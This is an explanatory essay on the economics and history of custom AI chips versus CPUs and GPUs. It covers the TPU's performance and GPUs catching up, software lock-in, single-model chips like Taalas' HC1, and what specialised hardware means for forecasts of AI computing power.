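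Epiphany-V was an unusually good candidate for this approach. Its 1,024 processors are copies of one tile with about 4.5 million transistors, and more than half of the chip's area is memory. It was also Olofsson's fifth generation of the same architecture, although he rewrote 95% of the code. Counting the repeated tile only once, the team designed about 870 transistors an hour. If Hsu worked 200 hours a month on his first chip, he designed about 60 an hour. By that estimate, productivity rose about 15-fold in 30 years. Epiphany-V has more than 100,000 times as many transistors as Hsu's chip, mostly through copying.

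Olofsson published his results before the chips came back from the factory, so they show how cheaply a small team could finish a design, but not whether the chip worked. Repeating this for a fixed-function chip would work best with a task that also needs many identical circuits, as the tasks that gain most from special hardware often do.

### Google's learned placement

Machine learning could automate more of the work. The best-known attempt is Google's method for placing macros, which are large blocks such as memories. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes the method. A neural network places the macros one at a time on a grid. A conventional method then places the small cells, and the network gets a score based on the estimated length of the wires and how crowded they are. The network learns from these scores, first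 on earlier designs and then on the new one.

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that in under six hours the method produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers, who could need months. Google used the method in designing its TPUs.

Other researchers questioned whether the method was better than existing software. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested Google's published code, together with their own reconstruction of missing parts, in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. A commercial tool and simulated annealing, a much older method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones, usually gave better results. Igor Markov (2024) went further, arguing in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the *Nature* paper had left out important data and used weak comparisons.

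Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the training on earlier designs, used much less computing power and stopped training too soon. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Google says its method, now called AlphaChip, has placed blocks in several generations of TPU, with wires about 3% to 6% shorter than in its engineers' layouts.

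Google's use of the method in real products is good evidence that it works, but not that it beats the best commercial tools. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, because the TPU designs are secret. Either way, wires that are 6% shorter won't decide whether a custom chip beats a CPU. Saving weeks of engineers' time would be more useful, but only if placement is holding up the project.

### Chips designed by AI

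Engineers have used AI to design whole processors. In 2023 researchers at New York University reported in *Chip-Chat* that an engineer had designed a small 8-bit processor with GPT-4. They sent it for manufacture on a shared 130-nanometre run. GPT-4 wrote the hardware description, while the engineer planned the work and helped it fix mistakes.

The same year, a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences described a more automatic method in *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*. Their program took about five hours to work out the logic of a CPU from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The team had the chip made at 65 nanometres. It ran Linux, but only at about the speed of an Intel 486SX from the early 1990s, far slower than chips people had designed for the same node.

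AI agents can now carry out more of the stages without help. In 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its agent had turned a 219-word specification into the full layout of a simple CPU in 12 hours. Simulation predicted that the CPU would run at about 1.5 GHz. But the layout used a 7-nanometre process that exists only as a model for research and teaching, so no factory could have made the chip as designed. So far, the result provides little evidence about faults that appear only in real silicon, such as those in the first Deep Blue chips.

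All three projects produced general-purpose processors. A CPU is a convenient test because its instruction set defines exactly what it should do, and plenty of test programs already exist. The designer of a new accelerator may have to write both the specification and the test programs from scratch.

### Who gains from better tools

CPU and GPU makers can buy the same tools as custom-chip designers, so a tool that makes every circuit 10% faster leaves a custom chip's lead unchanged. Google, for example, has used AlphaChip for both its TPUs and Axion, a general-purpose server CPU.

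Lower design costs help low-volume chips more than high-volume ones. If better tools halve a $35 million design budget, a company making 10,000 chips saves $1,750 per chip, while one making a million saves only $17.50. In Thompson and Spanuth's break-even model, halving the one-off cost would also halve the number of buyers a custom chip needs.

Faster design also helps. If CPUs double in speed every 1.5 years, finishing a chip in one year instead of three makes its speed advantage over CPUs at launch about 2.5 times as large. CPU makers can shorten their projects too, but they already release new models regularly, so a team that previously spent many years on one chip has more to gain.

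Better layout tools can save only a limited amount because layout is only part of the design cost. Of the $725 million that IBS estimates for a 2-nanometre chip, $314 million is for software and $154 million for verification. Even if everything else cost nothing, the total would fall by only about a third. Large companies also have an advantage because they can reuse software, tests and circuits from earlier chips. A newcomer can license some of these. Arm, which licenses processor designs, says in Semiconductor Engineering's article that its ready-made circuits saved one customer 80 engineer-years.

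The tools are also expensive. Nick Ilyadis of the FPGA maker Achronix says that updated tools may cost 25% more with each generation. Marc Swinnen of Ansys, which sells such tools, says their price is never the deciding factor in the economics of a chip. But price matters less to a large company than it did to Olofsson, whose layouts took two to four times as long partly because he couldn't afford more licences.

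Free tools could help, but *Enabling Capabilities for Infrastructure and Workforce in Electronics and ASICs* (2022) reports that they had struggled to keep up with complex chips, and that particle physics groups relied on costly commercial software. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025) notes that free tools had since produced designs that factories could make. But its own comparison with commercial software used a 130-nanometre process, and it describes analog circuit layout as still challenging.

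These costs are affordable when demand is high enough. *Chiplet Cloud* cites an estimate that running ChatGPT on GPUs cost $255 million a year, so a $35 million design would pay for itself within a year if it cut that bill by 14%. Adapteva, however, ran out of money, so it never produced its 64-processor chip of 2011 in volume, though Olofsson says the chip was the most energy-efficient processor available.

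## AI chips since 2015, and how narrow a chip can afford to be

Researchers keep changing how neural networks work, whereas Bitcoin miners all compute the same function and the rules of chess stayed the same while engineers built chess machines. A chip that suits this year's neural networks may suit the next ones badly, so the designer of an AI chip has to decide how much flexibility to give up for speed.

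### Google's first TPU

Google had considered special chips since 2006. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) explain in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that it waited because few of its programs suited special hardware, and those few could run almost free on spare capacity in its datacentres. Then in 2013 Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its datacentres to handle speech recognition. It started a rush project for a chip that would run trained networks at a tenth of the cost of GPUs, and kept buying GPUs for training. The chip, called the TPU, was in service 15 months later.

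Its main part is a grid of 256 × 256 = 65,536 multipliers. In each clock cycle, every multiplier can multiply two 8-bit whole numbers and add the product to a running sum. The clock runs at 700 MHz, so if a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, the peak speed is

65,536 × 2 × 700 million = 92 trillion operations per second.

The network's weights stay in the grid while the input data enters from one side and passes from each multiplier to the next. The chip can use a number up to 256 times after reading it from memory once, which avoids many memory reads that would use a lot of energy. The TPU also has no caches or circuits for predicting which way a program will branch. Control circuits take up only 2% of its area.

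Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with the other processors in Google's datacentres in 2015, an Intel Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80, a card with two GPU chips. They used six neural networks that represented 95% of the TPU's work.

| | Intel Haswell CPU | One Nvidia K80 chip | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 22 nm | 28 nm | 28 nm |
| Peak speed, trillion operations per second | 2.6 (8-bit) | 2.8 (32-bit) | 92 (8-bit) |
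| Memory bandwidth, billion bytes per second | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Power when busy | 145 W | 98 W | 40 W |
| Measured speed on Google's mix of work | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

The TPU was 15.3 times as fast as the K80 chip on Google's mix of work, and 13.2 times as fast if all six networks count equally. Both chips use a 28-nanometre process, so the difference comes from design. On individual networks, the TPU ranged from equally fast to 60 times as fast.

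Most of the TPU's multipliers were idle most of the time because its memory couldn't deliver weights fast enough. The chip averaged 21 trillion operations per second, against a peak of 92 trillion. Keeping the multipliers busy required about 1,350 multiplications for every byte of weights read, but four of the six networks performed only 64 to 200. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the TPU would have been about three times as fast with the type of memory used in the K80.

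The TPU also benefited from Google's developers needing answers within a few milliseconds. GPUs are most efficient when they process many requests together, but users have to wait while a batch fills up. With a limit of 7 milliseconds on one network, the K80 GPU reached only 37% of its top speed, while the TPU reached 80% of its own.

The comparison with the CPU is less fair. Google ran the CPU's networks with 32-bit numbers because rewriting them for 8 bits was a lot of work. On the one network it did rewrite, the CPU became about 3.5 times as fast. If all six had gained as much, the TPU's lead over the CPU would have been about 8-fold instead of 29-fold.

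The K80 was also an old design. It went on sale in November 2014, but Nvidia's Ian Buck said in The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* that Nvidia had designed its architecture in 2009 for scientific computing. The K80 had no circuits for 8-bit arithmetic.

### How the GPU absorbed the TPU's advantage

Nvidia added 8-bit arithmetic in the P4 and P40, which it announced in September 2016. The P40 had a peak speed of 47 trillion operations per second, 17 times that of a K80 chip but about half that of the TPU. It could draw 250 watts, compared with 75 for the TPU.

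Nvidia then claimed that the P40 was twice as fast as the TPU in practice, but the claim compares different tasks and doesn't show which chip was faster. Nvidia's chart showed the P40 running GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, and The Next Platform calculated that this meant 560,000 images per second against the TPU's 280,000. The 280,000 figure in Google's paper is for a simple five-layer network. On an 89-layer image network, the TPU processed 4,700 per second.

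Nvidia's next design, Volta, is better evidence that GPUs caught up. It introduced Tensor Cores, which multiply matrices, in 2017. Nvidia's slides from that year list its peak speed as 120 trillion operations per second, more than the first TPU's. Volta also did these operations on 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for training.

The TPU's peak speed was 33 times that of the K80 chip. With speed doubling every 1.5 years, the catch-up formula gives about seven and a half years for GPUs to close that gap, but they took about two. The formula assumes that general-purpose chips improve at their usual rate, whereas Nvidia copied the matrix units that made the TPU fast. Adding them made commercial sense because Nvidia could sell them to the whole AI market, and the rest of the GPU still ran everything else.

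Google kept pace by repeatedly redesigning the TPU. The second version, also from 2017, could train networks as well as run them. It could therefore do more of the GPU's work, while the GPU had gained a matrix multiplier like the TPU's.

The Next Platform put the street price of a P40 at about $4,700 and of a P4 at $2,100, and argued that the TPU made sense only if Google could do the same work for less. Google has never published what the TPU cost it.

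### GPUs and custom chips today

According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), Google released Ironwood, its seventh TPU, in November 2025, and Amazon began shipping Trainium3, its first 3-nanometre AI chip, that December. The table compares both chips with two Nvidia GPUs, using the makers' own specifications.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes per second | Upper limit for one user of Llama 3 8B, tokens per second |
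|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1,979 | 3.35 | 210 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 4,500 | 8.0 | 500 |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 4,614 | 7.4 | 460 |
| Amazon Trainium3 (2025) | 2,517 | 4.9 | 310 |

In 2015, Google's custom chip had 33 times the peak speed of Nvidia's GPU. Google's current chip has a specified peak speed 3% higher than that of Nvidia's GPU from a year earlier, and slightly less memory bandwidth. Nvidia has since begun shipping its next generation, Rubin. The two kinds of chip have become very similar, and both now have large matrix multipliers and stacks of fast memory.

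The last column is a calculation. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory. Llama 3 8B has 16 billion bytes of weights at 16-bit precision, so a chip that reads 8 trillion bytes per second can't produce more than 500 tokens per second for a single user, and its multipliers hardly matter. Patel and Singh conclude that memory, rather than arithmetic, is the main limit on chips for language models.

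None of these figures comes from an independent test. Epoch AI warns that chips with the same rated speed can differ in memory and software stability, so one may be much more useful than another for a particular job. It considers comparisons by rated speed most accurate for training, which depends more on arithmetic. Power is also hard to compare, because the usual figure is a rated maximum for the chip alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole datacentre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips.

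Custom chips seem to have a clearer advantage in price, but part of that advantage arises because Epoch AI's GPU prices include Nvidia's profit. A company that designs its own chip avoids paying that profit, even if the chip is no better than a GPU. This saving may now be a stronger reason to build a custom chip than speed.

### Who supplies AI computing power

Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's rated 8-bit speed by that of an H100, so an Ironwood chip counts as about 2.3.

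Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of these (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million), so they provide roughly a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI is least confident about its figures for Amazon's Trainium, which rely on indirect evidence.

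Custom chips make up a smaller share of revenue than of computing power, because a custom chip that a company makes for itself costs less than a GPU of the same rated speed. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs account for about 80% of spending on AI accelerators, and a projection that Nvidia alone will keep 70–75% of the market through the decade.

Google gets about three-quarters of its computing power from its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while the other large cloud companies depend mostly on Nvidia. Meta and Microsoft also have custom chips, but make far fewer than Google and Amazon. In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power. This is weak evidence about whose design is better, because Nvidia's official sales there had stopped after the US tightened its export rules.

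### Software lock-in

If custom chips match GPUs on paper and cost less, more companies should want them. Software is one reason that most still buy GPUs.

The program that describes a neural network is short. Google's six networks took 100 to 1,500 lines each in TensorFlow, its programming framework for machine learning. Rewriting the longest would cost about $16,500 at the $11 per line that Thompson and Spanuth assume. Google's developers rarely had to rewrite anything, because the same TensorFlow code could run on a GPU or a TPU. Jouppi and colleagues count this among the reasons for the TPU's success. They contrast it with Microsoft's FPGAs, which needed long programs in a hardware description language to reach their best speed.

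The expensive software is the layer underneath, which turns these short programs into instructions for a particular chip. It includes compilers, drivers and kernels. Kernels are routines that programmers tune by hand for common operations, and one that is fast on one chip can be very inefficient on another. The first TPU had been in service for 18 months before Google improved the software that managed its on-chip memory. The new version cut the largest program's memory needs from 24 to 14 megabytes.

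Nvidia has a long head start with this software. In 2017 slides, it reported that CUDA downloads had grown fivefold in five years, and the number of GPU developers 15-fold. The code these developers write for Nvidia's chips attracts more developers.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, tracks which chips researchers name in their papers. Nvidia still dominates, but mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, and of Huawei's Ascend 910 from 137 to 213, while mentions of TPUs fell by 7%. This is only indirect evidence of lock-in, because a count of papers misses most commercial use. Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs until 2026, so few outside researchers would have had their own.

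Lock-in is weaker for the largest users, because a company that spends billions on computing can pay engineers to adapt its software to another chip, while a university group usually can't. Anthropic, for example, gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, and Epoch AI names it as one of the companies outside Google buying TPUs in 2026.

### The hardware lottery

Existing hardware can also influence which algorithms people invent. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better.

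Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the methods by 1989, but CPUs were bad at the large matrix multiplications they required, and the idea didn't win wide acceptance until about three decades after its main parts were in place. That changed when people began to use GPUs. In 2012, Google researchers needed 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

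Hooker worries that AI chips now hold back other ideas, as CPUs once held back deep learning. Her example is capsule networks, an image-recognition method meant to cope better with rotated objects. They use unusual operations, including one that routes the output of groups of artificial neurons according to whether the groups agree. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that these operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. The GPU's programmability didn't help much, because most of its speed comes from circuits for matrix multiplication.

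Hooker says that developing a chip typically takes two to three years, and that the chip is worth developing only if people use it for more than three years after that. The designer therefore has to predict which calculations will matter five or six years after the project starts.

In July 2016, simple layered networks made up 61% of the workload on Google's TPU, and recurrent networks, which read a text or recording step by step, made up another 29%. A year later researchers introduced the transformer, which later replaced recurrent networks in language models. A chip that could run only recurrent networks would have lost most of its use within a few years. Hardware researchers were also focusing too narrowly at the time. All nine papers on neural-network accelerators at the leading computer architecture conference of 2016 dealt with convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images,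 which made up 5% of Google's workload.

The TPU avoided this problem because it accelerates matrix multiplication, which all these networks need. Even so, details of its design suit some networks better than others. One recurrent network multiplied matrices of 600 × 600 numbers. The TPU has to split such a matrix into nine pieces to fit its 256 × 256 grid of multipliers. Each piece takes 2 microseconds, for a total of 18. A 512 × 512 grid, with four times as many multipliers, would need only four pieces, but each would take four times as long, raising the total to 32 microseconds.

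Hooker doubted in 2020 that making neural networks larger would keep improving them. So far it has, and the companies that designed their chips around matrix multiplication have done very well. This doesn't refute her argument, because nobody knows how the alternatives would have done with equally good hardware. She admits that this is very difficult to test, which also makes her argument difficult to disprove.

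*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models. Chips that suit transformers might hold back text diffusion, which produces a whole passage at once and refines it in several steps. But many text diffusion models are built from transformer layers, so today's GPUs can run them well. The concern is more serious for chips that can only produce text one token at a time.

### The case for a broad programmable base

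Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law How AI Scaling Laws Shape Computer Architecture*, uses a simple model to argue that most of an AI chip should stay programmable. Suppose that a designer gives a fraction x of the chip to fixed circuits and the rest to programmable ones. The work also has two parts. For a share S, more computing keeps improving the result, so researchers keep changing how they do it, and Lu assumes that it has to run on programmable circuits. The remaining share, 1 − S, is settled work that fixed circuits can do R times as efficiently. The total running time is

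T = (1 − S) / (1 + (R − 1)x) + S / (1 − x).

The first term falls as the designer adds fixed circuits, and the second rises because less room is left for programmable ones. Starting from a fully programmable chip, a small fixed part saves (1 − S)(R − 1)x on the settled work and costs Sx on the changing work. It is worth adding only if the saving is larger, which gives the condition

R > 1 / (1 − S).

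If half the work is settled and fixed circuits are ten times as efficient as programmable ones, the best design gives them a sixth of the chip and takes 20% less time than a fully programmable chip. If 90% of the work keeps changing, fixed circuits are worth including only if they are more than ten times as efficient, and at 95% the threshold rises to 20 times. Lu adds that this efficiency ratio, R, tends to fall over time because designers adapt programmable chips to whatever work has become most important, as they did by adding Tensor Cores to GPUs.

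The model is meant to clarify the choice and contains no measurements. Nobody has measured S for a real AI workload. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that changing work can't use fixed circuits, when in practice much of it can. Networks have changed a lot since 2015 but still consist largely of matrix multiplications, which fixed multipliers do very well.

Lu deals with this by counting hardware for matrix multiplication as programmable, since so many different networks can use it. By that definition, the TPU is an example of a broad base. Lu's model is then an argument against circuits that serve only a single network or one type of network, but it gives little reason to doubt custom AI chips in general. Lu also accepts that tightly customised chips can work very well when the workload is stable.

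### Chips for transformers, and for one model

Some start-ups are betting that transformers will last. Patel and Singh name Etched and d-Matrix among the companies designing chips specifically for them. In 2024 Etched claimed that a server with eight of its Sohu chips would produce more than 500,000 tokens per second when running a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Etched published this figure before customers had the chip.

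Transformers have changed considerably since 2017, though. While a model generates text, it keeps a record of every earlier token, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. For a text of about 4,000 tokens, the cache takes 2.1 billion bytes in Llama 2 7B but only 0.54 billion in the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, where several parts of the network share one record. DeepSeek's models compress the cache further, to about a tenth of what the original method needs. Many recent models also send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, which makes memory access irregular.

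A transformer-only chip has to support such changes or miss the savings. If its designers leave enough flexibility for unforeseen changes, it becomes more like a GPU.

Taalas' HC1 goes furthest, because it builds the weights of one model into the silicon and so doesn't have to fetch them from a separate memory. The table of current chips shows why this helps. To produce 17,000 tokens per second for one user, an ordinary chip would have to read Llama's 16 billion bytes of weights 17,000 times a second. That takes a bandwidth of 272 trillion bytes per second, 34 times what Nvidia's B200 offers. Even with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the chip would need more than eight times the B200's bandwidth.

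A chip with built-in weights still needs ordinary memory for the key-value cache, which differs for every conversation. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the cache of a model like Llama 3 8B would take 17.2 billion bytes, more than the weights. So the advantage of built-in weights should shrink as texts get longer.

Taalas has made working HC1 chips and put a demonstration online, which is more than most start-ups with very narrow designs have done. The company admits that storing the weights with 3 or 6 bits makes the answers somewhat worse. The model on the chip was also about a year and a half old when Taalas presented the chip in February 2026.

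The narrower the chip, the more a change of model costs its owner.

| Chip | New weights for the same network | New kind of transformer | Network that isn't a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU or TPU | load them | new software | new software, perhaps slow |
| Transformer-only chip | load them | new software, or a new chip if the circuits don't support it | new chip |
| Chip with built-in weights | new chip, except for small adjustments | new chip | new chip |

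Suppose a GPU and a single-model chip cost the same, and the GPU stays useful for four years. An owner who changes models every year needs four single-model chips, so each has to do more than four times as much work per year as the GPU to be cheaper. If the owner changes models every six months, the multiple rises to eight. Both multiples would be lower if the single-model chips used less electricity for the same work.

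The HC1's almost tenfold speed advantage is for a single user. A GPU can read a weight once and use it for many users' tokens at the same time, so its total output is much higher than its speed for any one user. A company with many customers needs to compare chips by total output per dollar, which can't be worked out from single-user speed.

Larger models are harder to replace. A model with 70 billion parameters has almost nine times as many weights as Llama 3 8B. If one chip can hold only the smaller model, the larger one needs about nine chips, each storing a different part of it. Taalas would then have to change the two metal layers on all of those designs for each new model of that size.

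### When a fixed chip is worth it

A fixed chip can still be worth building if its workload is large and stable enough. Patel and Singh compared many kinds of accelerator and found that GPUs remain the flexible default and do most of the training, while custom chips win on stable, high-volume work. Video compression is an example of such work. A compression standard stays the same for many years and billions of people use it, so phone makers can build it into their chips without much risk.

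The best language models are soon surpassed, and a company that competes on quality will want to replace them. But many products don't need the best model. A program that transcribes speech or sorts customer emails may work well enough with a model several years old, and its owner might prefer one that is much faster and cheaper to run. Chips built for a single model have a good chance in that market if sales there can cover the one-off design cost and buyers believe they will still want the same model in a few years.

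Even a company's own large workload may not justify a separate chip. Tesla designed its Dojo chips to train networks on video from its cars, and a different line of chips to run the trained networks inside the cars. It closed the Dojo project in August 2025. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said it made no sense to divide the company's resources between two quite different designs, and that the coming car chips would be at least fairly good at training too. Tesla still had plenty of networks to train, but it chose the more flexible of its two custom chips because it didn't want to keep redesigning both. In January 2026 Musk announced that work on a third Dojo generation would resume, now that the design of the next car chip was in good shape.

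## What the question means for forecasts of AI computing power

Many AI forecasters try to predict when a certain amount of computing power will become affordable. Custom chips make this harder because forecasters must decide how much general-purpose computing a dedicated chip is equivalent to, and whether its speed advantage will keep growing or is a one-time gain.

### How Moravec counted Deep Blue

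Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power of the brain from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each for an edge or movement in one part of the image, and handles about ten images a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

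1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach this in the 2020s.

Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Chess programs on ordinary computers executed about 16,000 instructions per position, and Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second. Multiplying the two gives 3.2 trillion instructions per second, which Moravec rounded to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, so the estimates are consistent if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec found plausible.

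This is a weak check because nobody has measured what fraction of Kasparov's brainpower he could apply to chess. A tenth or a hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

The number of instructions per position is also very uncertain. Fotland's *Deep Blue chip talk* (1998) reported a lecture in which Hsu put it at about 10,000. A year later, Hsu wrote "up to 40,000".

| Basis for the conversion | Instructions per position | Deep Blue's speed, instructions per second | Share of Moravec's brain estimate |
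|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, 1995 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 0.4 to 0.6 trillion | 1/250 to 1/170 |
| Hsu's 1998 lecture | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 1/50 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 16,000 | 3.2 trillion | 1/30 |
| Hsu, 1999 | up to 40,000 | up to 8 trillion | up to 1/12 |
| Speed at which Stockfish 8 matches Kasparov's rating | – | 68 million | less than 1/1,000,000 |

These figures measure different things. Moravec counted the work ordinary chess programs did for each position, while Hsu estimated what a CPU would need to copy his chip's work. The last row is an estimate of the speed an ordinary computer would need to play as well as Kasparov, based on the simulated matches in *Measuring hardware overhang*.

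According to a caption to Moravec's data, *AI's Sudden Boil*, he placed chess machines on the same chart as ordinary computers by rating each at the minimum general-purpose power that could emulate it. If emulating Deep Blue means playing as well as it did, that minimum depends on the best software available, and it fell about 44,000-fold once programmers had written Stockfish. At the yearly doubling of computer power that Moravec saw in the late 1990s, that difference equals about 15 years of growth, compared with only two years for the fourfold gap between Hsu's two figures.

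Moravec put Deep Blue's power at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for general-purpose work. An estimate of the world's computing power that used the chess figure would overstate Deep Blue's value for any other program 3,000-fold.

The same difficulty arises in judging whether Moravec's forecast came true. His target of 100 million MIPS is 100 trillion instructions per second, and he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Epoch AI puts its 2025 price at $26,000, so $1,000 bought about 76 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's newer GB300 offers 2.3 times as much per dollar, or roughly 180 trillion for $1,000. If one 8-bit operation counts as one instruction, AI chips reached Moravec's target on time.

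But a typical PC of about 2020 ran at around 100,000 MIPS, a thousandth of the target. The count based on AI chips is more relevant for neural networks, and the PC's figure is more relevant for programs with many branches and irregular memory access.

### Three ways to forecast

Forecasters can extrapolate the price of computing without predicting which kind of chip will provide it. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, argues that it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in 20 years than which architecture will provide it. Buyers have a strong incentive to get cheaper computing, but care much less about how engineers achieve it.

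The long history of computing supports this. By Moravec's figures, the amount of computing that a dollar bought rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. The improvement continued as engineers moved from gears to electromechanical switches, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. But its pace rose from about 19% a year in the first period to about 41% in the second, so the past trend is a more reliable guide to the direction of future change than to its rate.

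Muehlhauser put very little weight on using such trends to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude and better software can make up for slower hardware. He also noted that a better FPGA, for example, could matter a great deal without changing the usual count of operations per second. So even a forecast that ignores architecture needs a measure that includes the gains from custom chips.

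*Moore's Law and AGI Timelines*, a 2017 blog post, tried to account for specialisation. It aimed to extrapolate the number of TPUs shipped, because manufacturing costs tend to fall as total production grows, but did not find enough data. It instead used general trends to forecast that AI computing would become ten times cheaper per decade, which means about 26% more computing per dollar each year.

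The second approach adds a separate speed-up for AI chips. In *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, Turchin argues that the computing power available for AI grows much faster than Moore's law because of specialised chips, larger clusters and bigger budgets. He divides the history of AI hardware into periods dominated by CPUs (until 2012), GPUs (until 2016) and TPUs. He expected neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, to follow from about 2019.

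Turchin's best example of fast growth is a pair of Nvidia computers for deep learning. The DGX-1 cost $149,000 in 2017, and the DGX-2 cost $400,000 in 2018. Nvidia said the DGX-2 trained networks ten times as fast, which works out to almost four times as much training per dollar after one year.

Performance per dollar did not keep growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, or roughly 49% more each year. Fourfold annual growth would have produced a 260,000-fold gain over those nine years. Neuromorphic chips haven't become the dominant hardware either.

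Turchin also lists speed-ups that companies and research agencies had promised, many of them 100-fold or more. Multiplying them together, which he doesn't do, would be a mistake because stacked chips, neuromorphic chips and chips that calculate inside their memory all aim to reduce the time and energy spent moving data. Once one has removed most of that waste, little remains for the others. Still, Turchin was looking for the earliest plausible date for dangerous AI, so it made sense to consider optimistic cases.

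The third approach treats specialisation as a one-off gain. Performance jumps when buyers switch to a new kind of chip, then growth returns to its slower trend. This pattern fits the accelerator wall and the history of Bitcoin mining chips.

### "AI and Compute" and its critics

OpenAI's 2018 post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually called "AI and Compute", is the best-known use of a hardware trend to forecast AI. It reported that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, about tenfold a year. Doubling every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, would have produced only 12-fold growth, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018).

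OpenAI attributed the growth in AI computing power partly to custom hardware (GPUs and TPUs), but mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. By its figures, most large results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, each rated at 1 to 2 trillion operations per second. From 2014 to 2016, most used 10 to 100 GPUs, each rated at 5 to 10 trillion. The chips became about five times as fast, while the number of chips rose at least tenfold.

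OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several years, partly because many start-ups were developing AI chips and some promised much better energy efficiency within one or two years. But it expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long companies could afford the rising cost of the largest AI experiments. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, had cost about $10 million, and that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the largest experiment would cost $20 billion after about four years, which was roughly the whole yearly research budget of Amazon or Google.

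Carey estimated that if specialised chips made computing 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the normal trend, they would delay the limit by only three to four years. A 1,000-fold saving is three tenfold savings, and rising costs would cancel each one in little more than a year.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel objected to the common conclusion that fast growth in AI computing power meant very capable AI would come sooner. If computing power had grown faster than people thought, each unit of it had contributed less to AI's progress than they thought, and the growth was less likely to last.

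Garfinkel's objection also applies to custom chips. Suppose a forecaster attributes a past improvement in AI to a tenfold increase in computing power, then learns that specialised chips had made the increase 30-fold. The forecaster should raise the estimate of past growth, but also assume that the next improvement of that size will take 30 times as much computing power, rather than 10.

The tenfold yearly growth ended. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Each dollar therefore buys about 1.4 times as much training computation as it did the year before. Fivefold growth is about 2.3 doublings a year. Cheaper computation accounts for only about half a doubling, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

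Price-performance matters more for the total supply of AI chips. The combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If these rates are comparable, better chips explain about two-fifths of the growth and higher spending the rest.

### What a one-off gain is worth

Estimates of the growth in price-performance vary widely. Epoch AI compares several older ones for GPUs, with doubling times from about 2 to 4.4 years, which correspond to growth of 40% down to 17% a year. Suppose that the rate is 35% a year, and that a new kind of chip makes AI computing three times cheaper. The gain brings every later milestone forward by

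ln(3) / ln(1.35) = 3.7 years.

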